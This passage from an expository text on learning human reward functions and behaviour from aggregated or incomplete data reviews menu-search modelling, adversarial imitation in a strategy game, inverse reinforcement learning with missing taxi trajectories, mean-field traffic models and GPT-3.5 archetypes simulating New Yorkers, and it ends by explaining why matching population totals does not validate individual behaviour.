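The second test used data from real people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used the completion times, and whether the item was in the menu, to estimate how long people's eyes rested on each point, how long selecting an item took and how often people remembered the layout. They chose the rewards for finishing the task instead of estimating them, so this test was more about the penalties for acting than about people's goals.

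| Average | Fitted model | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Time, item in the menu | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Time, item missing | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Eye movements, item in the menu | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Eye movements, item missing | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The times matched to within 10 per cent, but the simulated users made 41 per cent too many eye movements when the item was in the menu and 26 per cent too few when it was missing. Nobody would have noticed from the times alone that the model's behaviour was wrong.

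### Imitating players' statistics

Finding a new policy for every candidate reward takes too long in a complex environment. *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023) avoids this with a method called AILAD, which trains the reward and the policy together. The data came from 25 people playing a turn-based strategy game in which three heroes fight a group of enemies. Eight levels per person gave 200 training games, and the researchers reduced each game to seven numbers, such as shots fired, stabs received and heals used.

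A neural network called the discriminator takes the seven numbers from one game and estimates the probability $D$ that a person played it. At the end of each game, the agent receives the reward

$$r = \log D - \log(1 - D)$$

The reward is 2.2 if $D = 0.9$, 0 if $D = 0.5$ and −2.2 if $D = 0.1$. The agent therefore learns to produce numbers that look human, while the discriminator keeps learning to detect the remaining differences. The agent also receives new random numbers at the start of each game, which lets it develop many styles of play instead of one average style. When the researchers stopped updating the discriminator after some initial training, results got much worse. Ibarz and colleagues had seen a similar problem in Atari games when they froze a reward model.

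This reward measures what players typically do, which may differ from what they want. An ideal discriminator scores a set of numbers by how common it is in human games compared with the agent's games. Anything outside the seven numbers, including winning, earns no direct reward, even if every player cares about it.

| Average | Players, training levels | AILAD, training levels | Players, new level | AILAD, new level |
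|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Stabs | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Health lost by the heroes | 31% | 55% | 39% | 70% |
| Games won | 89% | 66% | 91% | 56% |

The agent nearly matched the players on shots and stabs but lost far more health and won far fewer games. An earlier method trained on the same seven numbers did worse still, winning 20 per cent of games on the training levels and 7 per cent on the new one. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest adding more measures of defence. That would probably help here, but they could see the problem only because they had also recorded who won. They acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees about overall behaviour, and argue that this matters less when game designers only need the statistics.

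### Trajectories with missing steps

A trajectory with gaps still follows one entity, so it avoids the problem of the two cities. The number-plate readings from Fortaleza have such gaps, because a car could travel several kilometres between sensors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) uses such records without guessing which route the driver took.

Suppose that a taxi's record shows it at A and later at D, with nothing in between. Under the current estimate of the reward function, drivers at A go to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. Half of the drivers at B continue to D, and so do a quarter of those at C. The probability of getting from A to D is then

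$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.40$$

A reward function that sent 80 per cent of drivers through B would raise this to 0.45. The incomplete record is therefore slight evidence for that reward function, even though nobody saw the taxi at B. Training adjusts the reward function to make all the observed journeys, including those with gaps, as probable as possible.

A real city has too many routes to list, so Mai and colleagues solve a set of linear equations instead:

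$$\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s')\,\pi(s'), \qquad \pi(\text{start of gap}) = 1$$

Here $P(s \mid s')$ is the probability of moving directly from $s'$ to $s$, and $\pi(s)$ is the probability of reaching $s$. One set of equations can handle every gap in trips to the same destination. If drivers can pass the same place twice, $\pi(s)$ is instead the expected number of visits to $s$, which can be higher than the probability of reaching it.

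The researchers tested this on 1,832 real taxi trips over 7,288 stretches of road. They removed a continuous part of each trip, learned a reward function from what remained, and checked how well it explained the complete trips. When less than 40 per cent of the data was missing, ignoring the gaps worked about as well as filling them using the equations. When 90 per cent was missing, the equations did clearly better. A rival method that filled gaps by listing possible short routes did worse than ignoring the gaps, because the missing parts were longer than the routes it could list.

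Filling gaps therefore helps mainly when records are very sparse. The test was also easier than many real cases, because the researchers chose the gaps at random and always kept the start and end of the trip. If drivers switch off their phones before visiting certain places, the equations will fill those gaps with ordinary journeys.

### Replacing the crowd with an average

Even a complete record of one driver may lack the surrounding traffic, which affects how good each route is. Recording what every other driver did is impractical in a large city. A mean-field model replaces the crowd with an average, assuming that one person's choice barely affects the whole. In *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to find out which average matters.

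The test was a simulated routing game with five origins, five destinations and 16 routes between each pair. That makes 400 possible trips, so a full description of the traffic lists the share of travellers making each one. But the network has only 56 roads, and the delay on a road depends only on how many travellers use it. If 30 per cent of travellers make one trip, 20 per cent make another, and only those two trips use a particular bridge, the bridge carries 50 per cent of travellers. The 56 road loads are therefore enough to calculate every delay.

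The reward model is not told how the roads work. For each record, it receives one traveller's trip and a sample of $K$ other trips made in the same traffic. A neural network $f$ turns each sampled trip into a list of numbers, and the model averages the lists:

$$m = \frac{1}{K}\left[f(\text{trip}_1) + f(\text{trip}_2) + \cdots + f(\text{trip}_K)\right]$$

Another network then predicts the traveller's reward from their own trip and $m$. The model has to transform the trips before averaging them. Averaging the raw descriptions would give how many people left each origin and how many used each road in the middle of the network. As in the two cities, these separate totals don't show which roads people took out of each origin.

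With 200,000 records and 1,024 sampled trips for each, the learned average predicted rewards better than either an average of raw descriptions or a network of the same size that received all 400 shares. The average of raw descriptions still did better than ignoring the traffic. Policies trained on the learned average were also closer to a Nash equilibrium.

A researcher using this method needs less information about the crowd, but not about each individual. Makkar and colleagues still needed a record of each traveller's trip and a sample of the traffic at the time. The simulator supplied the true reward for every record, whereas a real project would need human judgments or some other measurement. According to their theory, small traffic samples leave an error that more records cannot remove.

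The theory requires less than the unilateral coverage described earlier. The data only have to be good enough to evaluate one policy near equilibrium and one good response to it. But the full algorithm takes too long to run, so the experiment tested only the reward model.

### Asking a language model about each type of person

Chopra and colleagues do not learn a reward function. In their simulation of New York's 8.4 million residents during the pandemic, the language model GPT-3.5 predicts people's decisions directly. Asking about every resident would take millions of queries for each decision, so they ask about types of people, called archetypes:

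1. The software groups residents by characteristics such as age, gender, income and area.
2. A prompt describes a member of each group, the number of new infections, the time since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment. It then asks whether this person would choose to work, or to isolate at home.
3. The software asks each question several times, usually three, and treats the share of "yes" answers as the probability for everyone in the group. It then draws each resident's decision at random using this probability.
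4. The software adjusts three numbers in the equations for disease and unemployment until the simulated totals fit the public ones.

About 400 queries were enough for one weekly decision by the whole city. Calibrating to public totals changed how easily the virus spread and how people's willingness to work affected unemployment, but it did not correct the language model's answers.

The researchers compared the predicted changes in employment with official figures for December 2020 to March 2021. The match improved when the prompts included infections and stimulus payments, and the correlation was positive in three of the five boroughs. Three out of five is weak evidence, because at least three would be positive half of the time if each borough's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative.

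The forecasts are more impressive. Chopra and colleagues compared the archetypes with 8.4 million agents that followed hand-written rules, and with 300 agents that each had its own language-model query. They calibrated all three simulations to the same public data, then forecast 16 weeks of infections and 80 weeks of unemployment.

| Simulation | Squared error, unemployment | Squared error, infections |
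|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million residents, archetypes | 24.6 | 95 |
| 8.4 million residents, hand-written rules | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 300 individual language-model agents | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Taking square roots puts the archetypes' typical error 23 per cent below the rule-based agents' for unemployment and 82 per cent below it for infections. The poor result for the 300 individual agents may have more to do with scale than with their decisions, because each one represented 28,000 residents.

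GPT-3.5 may also have had an unfair advantage, because its training text could include accounts of what happened later in the pandemic. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably rule this out. Forecasting events that happened after the language model was trained would be a stronger test.

### Why matching the totals does not validate the individuals

A good forecast of the total is enough for some uses, but a reward function should also predict what people will do when their options change. Two models that fit past data equally well can predict different responses. Suppose a government pays people to stay at home, which raises the reward for doing so by 1. In the mixed city, the share at home rises from 50 to 73 per cent. In the split city, suppose each resident's preferred option has a reward 5 higher than the other, so each person almost always makes the same choice. The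 share at home rises only from 50 to 51 per cent.

The archetypes give everyone in a group of New Yorkers the same probability of working, and the prompt does not mention what a person did the week before. If GPT-3.5 answers "yes" two times out of three, then 67 per cent of the group work in any week, but only 20 per cent work four weeks in a row. If the same people worked every week, as Goldin's histories make more likely, 67 per cent would work all four weeks. The weekly totals would be the same in both cases, but different people would go a month without pay.

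Models with the wrong rules can fit totals too. Wu and colleagues simulated commuters who adjusted their routes by one rule, then fitted a model that assumed another. With enough data, the fitted model still predicted route choices reasonably well, so they caution that a good fit does not prove people learn in the assumed way. Chopra notes that several settings of a population simulation can fit the same observations. For example, infections might rise because the virus spreads more easily or because people are meeting more often.

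Checking individual behaviour requires records of individuals. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) separates differences between people from changes in the same person's behaviour, and points out that current tests of simulated populations do not check those changes. A researcher could follow a few hundred volunteers for several weeks, count how often they switch between working and staying at home, and compare the counts with those for the simulated residents. If a new payment or rule took effect during those weeks, the researcher could also check whether the simulated residents responded as real people did.
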